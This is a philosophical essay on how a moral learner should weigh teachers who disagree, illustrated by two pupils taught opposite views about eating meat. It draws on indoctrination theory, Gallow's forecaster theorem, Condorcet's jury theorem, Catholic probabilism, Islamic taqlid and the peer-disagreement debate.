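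Alasdair MacIntyre emphasised contact with other traditions. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that nobody can judge between moral traditions from neutral ground, but that one tradition can still defeat another. Sometimes the members of a tradition face problems they can't solve by their own standards. If they learn a rival tradition from the inside, as one might learn a second first language, they may find that it solves those problems and explains why their own tradition couldn't. They then have a reason to change that they can recognise by the standards they started with. But they must first admit that they can't solve the problems themselves and take outsiders seriously, and a teacher who wants to keep her pupils can discourage both.

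### Does trusting myself commit me to trusting others?

Some philosophers argue that a person should take outsiders seriously even if she has found nothing wrong with her upbringing. They start from the trust that she already places in herself. Ada can't prove that her own mind is reliable without using it, so she has to trust it to some extent. Foley, in *Self-Trust*, holds that this trust "radiates outward" to other people. The argument goes roughly like this:

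1. Ada trusts her own faculties and opinions without independent proof that they are reliable.
2. Other people's faculties resemble hers, and other people helped to form her opinions.
3. It would be inconsistent to trust herself and give no weight to people who are like her in these ways.
4. So, unless she has some particular reason for distrust, she should give their opinions some weight.

Allan Gibbard made a similar argument about judgements of what to do and feel in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Other people have partly shaped Ada's present judgements. If she relies on those judgements, she must think that such influence can lead her towards good ones, and it would be arbitrary to accept all the influence she has had so far and none from now on. Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that consistency commits people to a presumption in favour of what anyone else believes, according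 to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Zagzebski (2012) also argues that people should treat some others as authorities, including on moral and religious questions, on principles modelled on Raz's.

In *Epistemic trust in oneself and others*, Elizabeth Fricker rejects any such presumption and argues that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and in what circumstances. That seems right about strangers selling used cars, but it is harder to apply to morality, where a beginner has limited ability to check other people's judgement.

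Even if the argument works, it helps Ada only a little. Her faculties resemble those of Ben's teacher as much as her own teacher's, so she has the same initial reason to trust both. The argument does give her a reason not to dismiss Ben's teacher merely for being someone else's. Zagzebski (2009) advises her to go with whatever she trusts most on reflection when the beliefs of people she trusts conflict with her own. This advice is sensible, but a fanatic could follow it too.

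Ada also resembles other people more in some ways than in others. Her eyesight and memory work much like anyone's, but her moral reactions are most like those of people with a similar upbringing. The argument therefore gives her most reason to trust the people who are most likely to share her mistakes. By the same argument, she may conclude that she should trust herself somewhat less, because slaveholders were confident about slavery and had minds like hers, which their elders had formed in much the same way.

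### What makes teaching indoctrination?

Whether Ada can use any of this depends partly on how her elders taught her. About a century ago, "indoctrination" could simply mean teaching. Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, traces the word's bad reputation to the American philosopher John Dewey and the Progressive education movement, which linked it with authoritarian schooling. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether indoctrination is wrong because of its content, method, aim or result.

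Suppose Ben's teacher sincerely believes that animals exist for people to use. She teaches Ben this with arguments and answers to the usual objections. She hopes he will think about it for himself, but he grows up unable to take any objection seriously.

On a *content* account, she indoctrinated him if she taught him an ideology. But Ranalli (2022) points out in *Indoctrination* that lessons on why democracy is just would then count as indoctrination too. The account could be limited to bad ideologies, but people disagree about which ones are bad.

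On a *method* account, teachers indoctrinate when they bypass the pupil's reason, for instance by punishing questions. Ben's teacher didn't do this, or not obviously. Ranalli notes that skilled indoctrinators often supply arguments and rebuttals, so this account may miss the most skilled ones. It may also count too many ordinary teachers as indoctrinators, because, as Peters's paradox suggests, small children have to learn some things before they can assess them. Sonia Maria Pavel generalizes this objection in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), arguing that any definition of indoctrination will also cover some of the non-rational influences that children need to learn to think critically, such as a first language and family attachments. Pavel asks what it would mean for seven-year-olds to be suitably open-minded about the flag on their classroom wall.

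The philosopher of education Ivan Snook proposed an *aim* account, on which a person indoctrinates by intending pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White similarly thinks indoctrinators try to prevent reflection. On both versions, Ben's teacher would not count as indoctrinating him, though she closed his mind. Merry also gives weight to the aim. He thinks parents who tell a child what happens after death indoctrinate her only if they hope to make the belief unshakable, but he adds that parents owe their children some idea of what other people believe.

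By contrast, Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, judges teaching by its result. He counts teaching as indoctrination if pupils end up holding their beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument, whatever the teacher intended. Such beliefs are hard to correct because counter-evidence doesn't weaken their basis. Ranalli describes a related account on which the bad result is dogmatism, but notes that it isn't clear anything has gone wrong when pupils learn that the earth is round and dogmatically refuse to listen to flat-earthers.

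Someone examining her own upbringing will probably find its result the most useful thing to look at. Ada may never find out what her teacher intended, but she can ask whether she could state Ben's side fairly and what would change her mind. If she can't answer, she needn't find one person to blame. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) treats indoctrination as the work of a system in which several people with authority help to produce or reinforce a closed mind. A parent, a school and neighbours could do this together without intending to.

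### What may teachers present as settled?

*On Justification in Moral Education* (Prendergast, 2025) describes a problem that Hand's definition creates for anyone who teaches morality. Moral educators want children to believe that moral standards are justified. But reasonable people disagree about morality, and Hand considers it indoctrination to teach as settled what reasonable people dispute.

Hand's solution is that the disagreement doesn't go all the way down. Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, sorts moral standards into three groups:

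- *Justified* standards, such as keeping promises and not cheating, have decisive reasons in their favour. Teachers should aim to persuade pupils to accept them, by explaining those reasons.
- *Controversial* standards have inconclusive arguments on both sides. Teachers should explain the arguments and let pupils form their own views.
- *Unjustified* standards, such as a ban on homosexual acts, have decisive reasons against them. Teachers should help pupils see what is wrong with the supposed justifications.

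One of his examples of a controversial standard is "do not eat meat". If he is right, Ada's and Ben's teachers were both at fault for giving them a verdict, regardless of which teacher was correct.

His case for the justified standards starts from the *problem of sociality*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Copp. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, they care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there isn't enough of everything to go round. Groups of such people tend to fall into conflict and stop cooperating. To prevent this, they need to hold themselves and one another to rules that forbid killing, stealing and lying and that require fairness, promise-keeping and help for those in need.

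White imagines a pupil who accepts all this and still sees no reason not to steal sweets, since society will survive the theft. Hand replies that the argument gives the pupil a reason to become someone who doesn't steal, rather than a new reason each time they visit the shop. It would also be hard to pretend to be such a person all one's life, and most people care at least a little about those they would harm. This last point seems the strongest, but it makes one wonder why teachers shouldn't begin with it, as White would. When Jason pushes his little sister over, his mother tells him that he has hurt her, and White thinks this is reason enough. Prendergast defends White by pointing out that children can learn arithmetic properly without first learning the foundations of mathematics.

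Prendergast also reports a more troubling objection from John Tillson, that rules which keep the peace within a society may be consistent with slavery. Hand could reply that slavery is a conflict, since people resist it. But a well-armed community might contain that resistance for generations. It could teach its children all of Hand's basic rules and his justification for them, and the children might never think to apply them to the enslaved people. To notice the omission, they would need the sympathy that White starts with.

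*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers may also mistake controversial standards for uncontroversial ones, and a teacher is most likely to do this when everyone around her agrees. Ferkany observes that Hand applies "indoctrination" only to beliefs, and apparently not to desires. Yet an upbringing also shapes what people want and whom they pity, and Ada relies on these feelings too when she reconsiders what her teachers told her.

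### How much independence does a learner need?

Levy thinks the common answer to all these dangers, that learners should think for themselves, is misleading. He imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and then explain that it mostly means listening respectfully. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name, because its defenders immediately have to add that it includes relying on other people.

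Levy would replace it with *intellectual interdependence*, a readiness to think with others and consult them. A person who does this well checks what others say by tests much like Goldman's, rather than trusting them blindly. Levy adds that people need one another even to discover whom to distrust. If everyone in Ben's town learned about meat from the same teacher, he is unlikely to find this out by thinking alone, so he needs someone to tell him.

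*Socializing Intellectual Autonomy*, from Cardiff University, suggests keeping the older ideal of intellectual autonomy but using feminist and left-wing social theory to make it less individualistic. MacIntyre (1999), in *Dependent rational animals*, holds that people need the virtues of both independent thought and acknowledged dependence.

There is a case for keeping both deference and independence. Levy mentions that groups often reason better when some members are stubborn, and that people who see themselves as thinking with others may be too easily intimidated. He replies that institutions such as anonymous peer review can protect dissent. But a village has no anonymous review. A girl who tells her family they are wrong about meat still has to eat with them, so she needs some ability to keep her view when everyone she loves disagrees.

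Levy also concedes that his ideal offers little to someone who grew up among falsehoods and never learned to tell good sources from bad. He says no other account of intellectual virtue would help such a person either. This is probably true, but it means she depends on somebody from outside reaching her.

Douglass had help of this kind, though he also had thoughts of his own. A slaveholder's wife in Baltimore began teaching him to read, and when her husband stopped her, Douglass got white boys in the street to continue the lessons. At about twelve he got a schoolbook with a dialogue in which a slave argues so well that his master frees him. He later wrote that the book's selections "gave tongue to interesting thoughts of my own soul".

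## When moral teachers disagree, can deference decide between them?

A learner who looks beyond her own upbringing, as Douglass did, soon meets teachers who contradict one another. Suppose Ada and Ben meet each other's teachers and come to trust both. One teacher says eating meat is wrong, and the other says it is permissible. Ada and Ben have always settled such questions by deferring to somebody, and they would like to settle this one the same way.

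Deference might play three roles for Ada and Ben. It might supply *evidence*, if each teacher's word makes her verdict more likely to be true. It might *break a tie*, if they agree to follow the older teacher only because they have to cook something tonight. Or it might serve as the *standard*, so that a verdict is correct because the proper authority gives it.

People easily confuse these jobs because a good judge seems to do all of them at once. Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars?* (2026), an essay from an American Muslim research organisation, discusses the Prophet Muhammad's warning to people who brought him disputes. He said he might rule for someone who merely argued better, and that a winner should not take what belonged to the other person. If two neighbours both claim a strip of land, a judge's ruling is evidence about who owns it, because he has heard both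 sides, and it breaks the tie so that they can stop quarrelling. But if the winner knows the strip isn't his, the ruling doesn't make it right for him to keep it.

### Who chooses the judge?

Suppose Ada resolves to settle every moral question by deferring, including the question of which teacher to believe. She then faces a regress:

1. Her two teachers disagree, so she can't accept what both of them say.
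2. To choose between them by deferring, she needs a third person to tell her which one to follow.
3. Other people could also give her that advice, and they may disagree with the third person.
4. To choose among these advisers by deferring, she needs yet another adviser, and so on.

Ada can't follow an endless chain of recommendations. Her teacher and the priest might recommend each other, but Ben's teacher and the doctor could do the same, so a circle doesn't show her which pair to trust. Otherwise the chain has to stop at someone. Stopping there is arbitrary if she has no reason for it, and if her reason is that the person seems honest and well informed, she has relied on her own judgement.

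A community can stop the regress in practice by agreeing on a final authority, such as a supreme court or a pope. This settles disputes among people who accept the authority, but each person still has to decide whether to accept it. Someone brought up under a different authority will want to know why this one should have the last word, and she can't settle that just by taking its word for it.

The regress doesn't show that deferring is unreasonable. A patient who uses her own judgement to choose between two surgeons still relies on the surgeon for the operation. Deference can also still supply evidence, just as a detective can weigh two witnesses against each other without finding a third to vouch for one of them. An arbitrary choice can be a good way to break a tie, too, if little depends on it. Ada and Ben could toss a coin to decide who cooks, but it would be careless to toss one to decide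 whether to eat meat, because one of the two possible mistakes might be much worse than the other.

### Splitting the difference

If each teacher's word is evidence, Ada needs a way to combine what they tell her. One natural plan is to trust each teacher fully when she hears only from that teacher, and to split the difference when she hears from both. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that this plan is coherent only if she is certain that the teachers will agree.

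Gallow's example is about two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, but the proof applies to any subject on which advisers say how likely something is. Suppose that Ada wants to do three things:

- If she learns only Al's forecast, she adopts it. If he says that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, she is 30 per cent confident of rain.
- If she learns only Bert's forecast, she adopts that.
- If she learns both, she takes a weighted average, perhaps giving more weight to the forecaster with the better record.

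In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz explains informally why this fails. Suppose that neither forecaster ever goes below 10 per cent, and that Al says 10. Bert will then say 10 or something higher, so once Ada hears from him, her confidence will be at least 10 per cent. If there is any chance that he will go higher, her confidence should already be a little above 10 per cent. But her policy of trusting Al requires it to be exactly 10.

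Gallow's proof covers every forecast, not just the lowest. Let *A* be Al's forecast, *B* be Bert's, and *w* be the weight Ada gives Al's forecast when she averages the two. Let E denote Ada's expected value.

1. Suppose that Al's forecast is *a*. Ada doesn't know what Bert will say, so her confidence in rain should be the average of what it would be after each forecast he might give, which is *wa* + (1 − *w*)E(*B* given *A* = *a*).
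2. Trusting Al requires this to equal *a*, so E(*B* given *A* = *a*) = *a*. Whatever Al says, Ada must expect Bert's forecast to be the same on average.
3. Trusting Bert similarly requires that E(*A* given *B* = *b*) = *b*.
4. It follows from step 2 that E(*AB*) = E(*A*²), and from step 3 that E(*AB*) = E(*B*²).
5. The expected squared difference between the forecasts is E(*A*²) − 2E(*AB*) + E(*B*²), which is therefore zero.
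6. A square can't be negative, so its average can be zero only if the forecasts are certain to be the same.

Ada therefore has to give something up, and Gallow suggests two options. She could keep averaging but not fully trust either forecaster alone. Suppose each always says either one third or two thirds, all four combinations are equally likely, and Ada weights their forecasts equally. If she hears only that Al said one third, her confidence in rain should be five twelfths, or about 42 per cent, because Bert may still say two thirds. Alternatively, she could rank the forecasters, following Al whenever the two differ and using Bert's forecast only as a hint of what Al's might be.

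Schwarz prefers to keep full trust in each adviser and combine their opinions more flexibly. If two detectives have studied different evidence and each is 80 per cent sure that Jones is guilty, it may be reasonable to be more than 80 per cent sure. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, show that Gallow's problem affects every rule that always puts the answer between two differing forecasts, at least if there are finitely many possible forecasts. They also discuss a rule that multiplies the odds. An 80 per cent chance is odds of four to one, so two such opinions give odds of sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent. With this rule, Ada can sometimes trust both advisers fully, though not always. The rule suits detectives with separate evidence better than the two teachers, who know the same facts about farms. If Ada multiplied their odds, she would probably count many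 of the same considerations twice.

Wroński and Gyenis also find that, if Ada uses a rule like averaging, she can't fully trust any adviser who might give a more extreme opinion than the other ever would. They find it troubling that her trust in one adviser depends on the other, and suspect that Gallow's conditions don't capture what trust is. The problem is less serious if Ada settles for nearly full trust. When she thinks her advisers are unlikely to disagree, she can trust one of them completely and the other to within a fraction of a percentage point.

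If Ada plans to average, knowing that another good teacher might disagree should affect how far she trusts her own teacher, even before she hears what the other one thinks. The theorem doesn't show that one of her teachers must be unreliable, or which of them is right about meat.

### Counting teachers

With more than two teachers, Ada could follow the majority. Suppose that three people judge a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that the advantage grows with the size of the group, but only if its members are right more often than not. Otherwise a larger group does worse:

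| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of three right | Majority of eleven right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

Whether Ada should follow the majority therefore depends on whether the people she asks are usually right about questions like hers. In a town where most people have learned something false about animals, asking more people would make the majority more likely to be wrong. She can't tell from the vote whether she lives in such a town, because the majority could be just as large if it were right.

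Even when the judges are good, a narrow majority is weaker evidence than it seems. If three independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time split two to one, the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge, because the dissenter's vote cancels out one of the other two. Asking three judges helps when they all agree, because they are then right about 93 per cent of the time.

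That advantage disappears if the judges, like Ben's fifty neighbours, all repeat one teacher's opinion. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, so is their unanimous verdict. A shared teacher can also prevent an independent judge's vote from affecting the verdict. Suppose two of the three judges repeat the teacher's opinion and the third thinks for himself. The two outvote him whenever he disagrees, so the majority's verdict is the teacher's.

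Judges can be useful without having had entirely separate upbringings. A former pupil who has looked for mistakes in her teacher's arguments gives Ada some new evidence, even if the pupil ends up agreeing with the teacher. Ada learns more by asking each person whether they would have noticed if the teacher had been wrong than by asking where they went to school.

### The theologian who says yes

Catholic theologians considered what believers may do when learned authorities disagree. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican who taught at Salamanca in Spain, argued that a person may act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable, a view that became known as *probabilism*. "Probable" here meant supported by good arguments or reputable authorities, rather than "more likely than not", so two contradictory opinions could both be probable.

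The usual defence of probabilism was that a doubtful law does not bind. If serious theologians disagreed about whether a certain loan was sinful, it seemed harsh to make a merchant resolve the question before doing business, and a confessor had no right to impose his own stricter opinion. Probabilists accepted that at most one of two contradictory opinions was true, so they weren't relativists. They claimed only that someone who followed a reputable authority did not sin by acting on an opinion that might be false. They used deference to decide what a person may do when the truth is in doubt.

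Blaise Pascal attacked the results in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, which he wrote to defend his friend Antoine Arnauld against the Jesuits. In the fifth letter, a friendly Jesuit explains that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable. He says that a man who can't sleep without supper has no duty to fast, and that a confessor must absolve a penitent who has followed a probable opinion, even if the confessor thinks it false. Pascal suggested that, with so many theologians to choose from, people could find one who would allow almost anything.

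Pascal chose the most lenient passages he could find and presented them for comic effect, so he was not a fair witness, but arithmetic supports his complaint. Suppose Ben can consult five independent teachers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If eating meat is wrong, the chance that at least one of them will permit it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If it is permissible, the chance is 99.8 per cent. Finding a teacher who permits it is therefore almost no evidence. If Ben began at 50 per cent and considers only that at least one of the five said yes, he should be about 55 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible. If he had picked a single teacher in advance and she had said yes, he could have been 70 per cent confident.

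The Church and its theologians developed several safeguards. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that people always act prudently if they rely on some probability, however slight. A later rule of thumb was that an opinion needed the support of five or six learned theologians who had reached it independently, which guards against counting one teacher's pupils as separate witnesses. Theologians also refused to apply probabilism where someone else might get hurt. For example, a hunter who thinks the shape in the bushes is probably a deer may not shoot if it might be a man.

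Other theologians wanted stricter rules. *Probabiliorists* allowed people to follow the more lenient opinion only if it was also the more probable. *Equiprobabilists* allowed it when the two opinions were about equally probable and the doubt was whether a law existed at all. If the doubt was whether an existing law had lapsed, they required people to keep obeying it.

Ben would find these rules hard to apply. The exception for harm to others covers his case if a pig counts as someone he might wrong, but his two teachers disagree about how much a pig matters morally.

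### Taking the cautious side

Matheson defends a principle opposed to probabilism. It says that someone ought not to do an act if she has considered it, ought at least to suspend judgement about whether it is a serious wrong, and knows that not doing it isn't wrong. In his example, Vlad is about to crush a car in a junkyard when one friend screams that her daughter is inside, while another is quite sure that the girl isn't. Vlad should wait, whether or not the girl is in the car, because going ahead would be reckless.

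Matheson applies this to meat. Informed and intelligent people disagree about whether eating it is a serious wrong, but in most circumstances hardly anyone thinks it wrong not to eat it. He concludes that people usually ought not to eat it. On his argument, eating meat is wrong because it risks doing something seriously wrong, much as crushing the car is wrong before Vlad has checked it. This leaves open whether Ada's or Ben's teacher was right about meat itself.

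The principle has less welcome consequences. It implies that many abortions are wrong simply because experts disagree about them. Matheson also considers a society whose moral experts disagree about whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong. Since it is permissible to stay single, the principle seems to forbid such a marriage. He replies that we could accept this result and blame the society's poor moral thinking, which has made a harmless act morally risky. Alternatively, we could weaken the principle so that it doesn't apply when holding back requires a morally significant sacrifice, such as giving up a loving marriage. The weaker principle still rules out eating meat for most people, but it applies to far fewer abortions, because continuing a pregnancy plausibly requires such a sacrifice too.

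The weaker principle is more plausible, but learners need some moral judgement to apply it. Teachers who disapprove of interracial marriage may also teach that giving up such a marriage is no great loss. The principle also gives a lot of power to anyone who can make a question look controversial. The Yaqeen Institute essay similarly warns, when discussing Islamic advice to avoid doubtful things, that extremists can manufacture doubt about ordinary practices.

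### Following a jurist

Islamic law has several schools, and their jurists disagree on many points. The eleventh-century scholar al-Juwayni defined *taqlid* as accepting what someone says without knowing the proof, and thought only people who can't assess the proofs may rely on it. SeekersGuidance's *Whom Should We Follow Amid Juristic Differences?* reports that most legal theorists consider taqlid a duty for such people, and quotes the jurist al-Amidi to that effect.

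The theorists also asked whether a disputed question has a right answer for the jurists to find. Fadel (2008) explains that most rulings were only probable. For example, revelation forbids grape wine, and jurists extended the ban to beer because they believed wine was forbidden for being intoxicating. They couldn't be certain of that reason, so they couldn't be certain that beer was forbidden.

One group, whom Fadel calls fallibilists, held that God has a ruling on every question and that jurists are trying to discover it. A sincere jurist who gets it wrong is not to blame, and God rewards his effort, though less than if he had been right. The other group, the infallibilists, held that where revelation is inconclusive, every sincere and careful judgement by a qualified jurist is correct. Al-Ghazālī, who took this view, argued that it makes no sense to call someone mistaken for breaking a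 rule nobody has told him about. He compared inconclusive evidence to a magnet, which attracts some materials and not others. He thought, for example, that neither of the first two caliphs was mistaken about how to divide public money. Abu Bakr, an ascetic, divided it equally, while Umar, who cared more about the community's worldly welfare, gave more to those who had contributed more.

This comes closer than probabilism to saying that Ada and Ben could both be right. But it would not make a pupil right merely because she agrees with a teacher. The judgement has to come from a qualified person who has inquired sincerely, and the duty to inquire sincerely is not relative to anyone. Infallibilists also thought that everyone who knows the clear commands of revelation must obey them. Even if two jurists are both correct, a layperson still has to decide which to follow.

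Jurists tried to make taqlid safer by limiting who could give rulings and on what. Al-Ghazālī, in *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, requires a jurist, among other things, to know where to find about 500 legal verses of the Qur'an. He allows that someone may be qualified in one field, such as inheritance, but not another. A jurist should also admit what he doesn't know, and al-Ghazālī reports with approval that Malik, the founder of one of the schools, answered "I don't know" to 36 of 40 questions. A jurist of bad character can still reason soundly and may follow his own conclusions, but others may not rely on his rulings. Al 'Alwani, in *The Scope of Taqlid*, adds that people may not use taqlid for fundamental beliefs, such as the existence of God, which they must hold from their own knowledge and conviction.

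None of these limits prevents someone from choosing whichever qualified jurist gives the answer they prefer. Muslim scholars called seeking out the easiest rulings *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, and combining rulings from different schools *talfiq*. Suppose a man washes for prayer, then cuts himself and afterwards touches his wife's hand. In the Hanafi school, bleeding means that he has to wash again, but touching her does not. In the Shafi'i school it is the other way round. If he follows the Shafi'is about blood and the Hanafis about touch, he can pray at once, although both schools would tell him to wash again.

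Ben could do something similar with pork from a factory farm. One teacher might tell him that making animals suffer is wrong but killing them painlessly is not. Another might tell him that killing animals is wrong but their discomfort matters little. Both would forbid the pork, but if Ben takes the first teacher's view of killing and the second teacher's view of suffering, he can eat it.

*Pemikiran Ulama Muta'akhkhirin Berhubung Pengamalan Konsep Talfiq* (Mohd Hafiz et al., 2023) finds that later jurists had three main objections to combining rulings: it leads to conclusions that most scholars reject, it encourages people to pick whatever is easiest, and it harms religion. But looking for a lenient ruling isn't always selfish. Under Hanafi law, a woman whose husband had disappeared could have to wait most of her life to remarry, and Ottoman judges sometimes sent such women to a judge from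 a more lenient school. Those judges were trying to relieve a real hardship, whereas Ben chooses a ruling because he likes pork, which has nothing to do with whether eating it is wrong.

A layperson who wants to choose honestly between teachers still needs a method. IslamOnline's *Dealing with Conflicting Fatwas* quotes the Egyptian scholar Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who says that a Muslim faced with conflicting rulings should choose the one that seems sound to his sincere conscience. So even someone who asks a scholar how to choose between scholars has to rely on his own judgement, as we would expect from the regress.

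This advice has support in the tradition. Al-Khatib's *Consult Your Heart* examines two sayings of the Prophet that seem to treat the self as a source of moral judgement. In one, the Prophet tells a man called Wabisa to ask his heart, whatever rulings others give him. The Yaqeen Institute's essay notes that a longer version also forbids the meat of domestic donkeys, and infers that the heart may not overrule a clear command. It adds that hearts need training, since what feels like conscience may only be conformity.

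The essay's two main examples show how much this leaves the learner to decide. It holds that Muslims defer too much to scholars who counsel silence about Gaza, and that Muslims who have come to accept same-sex relationships trust their own feelings too much. Someone with different moral views could say that people should follow the scholars on Gaza and their hearts on same-sex relationships. Deciding whose heart is well trained raises the recognition problem again.

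### When an equal disagrees

Once learners rely partly on their own judgement, they have to decide what to do when someone who seems to judge equally well disagrees. In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga defended the *equal weight view*. Suppose that, before thinking about a question, you expect that you and a friend would be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. On this view, you should still think so once you do disagree.

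Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she had seen the race correctly. After enough disagreements, she could be almost certain that she was the better judge, without checking any results. That would be absurd, so she shouldn't favour her own judgement.

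The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement about every controversial moral question, because thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about them all. Elga denied this because he thought people rarely consider their moral opponents as likely to be right as they are. He imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

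One could object that Ann is taking her own answers to the related questions for granted. Elga replied that if Ann set aside all her views on those questions, she would have too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgement, and so would have no reason to consider Beth either an equal or an inferior.

This probably describes accurately how people treat their opponents, but it is not very reassuring. A slaveholder could have discounted an abolitionist in the same way, because the abolitionist disagreed with him about property, scripture and race as well. McGrath warned that people credit good judgement to those who already agree with them, and Elga's view comes close to permitting them to do so.

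Elga's reply also works only when a disagreement runs deep. He accepted that a dispute between two people who share most of their moral outlook should often make both less confident. Ada and Ben agree about promises, cruelty to dogs and the basic facts about farming, and differ mainly about how much the suffering of farm animals counts. They have good reason to treat each other's teachers as roughly equal, so on Elga's view neither should stay confident. If many such people had each independently reached the opposite conclusion to Ada's, her opinion should count for very little.

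A pessimist about moral deference might object that changing one's mind because someone disagrees is itself a kind of deference. Hills has argued that disagreement alone is the wrong sort of reason to suspend a moral judgement, because it could never explain why an act is right or wrong. Fritz replies, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, that a person can respond to disagreement by becoming less confident, suspending judgement or switching sides. Only someone who switches sides believes a moral claim on another person's word, so objections to deference don't automatically apply to the other two responses.

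Fritz compares two people, Ephraim and Wanda, who both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also becomes slightly less confident when she learns that most people who have thought about a question for longer than she has disagree with her. She can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act for the right reasons, so her humility has not reduced her understanding.

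Suspending judgement is a more serious step because, on Hills's account, a person must believe that an act is wrong to understand why it is wrong. Fritz answers that people also lose this understanding when they suspend judgement to think over a hard question, and nobody objects to that. He adds that a good moral thinker wants to understand true beliefs and also to avoid false ones that only seem to make sense. Learning that sensible people disagree can help her avoid the false ones.

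Howell worries that borrowed beliefs fit badly with the rest of a person's outlook. That worry doesn't easily apply to these responses either, because someone who becomes less confident hasn't added a new belief.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they treated moral testimony as a reason to revise judgements but not to form them. Fritz's argument is convincing, but it leaves open how much less confident a person should become. It applies even more easily to Ada and Ben, who took their original beliefs on trust. If Ada suspends judgement because Ben's teacher disagrees with hers, she doesn't lose any understanding, since she had none. She and Ben could still cook a dish without meat tonight, since neither teacher objects to that, and continue discussing their disagreement.
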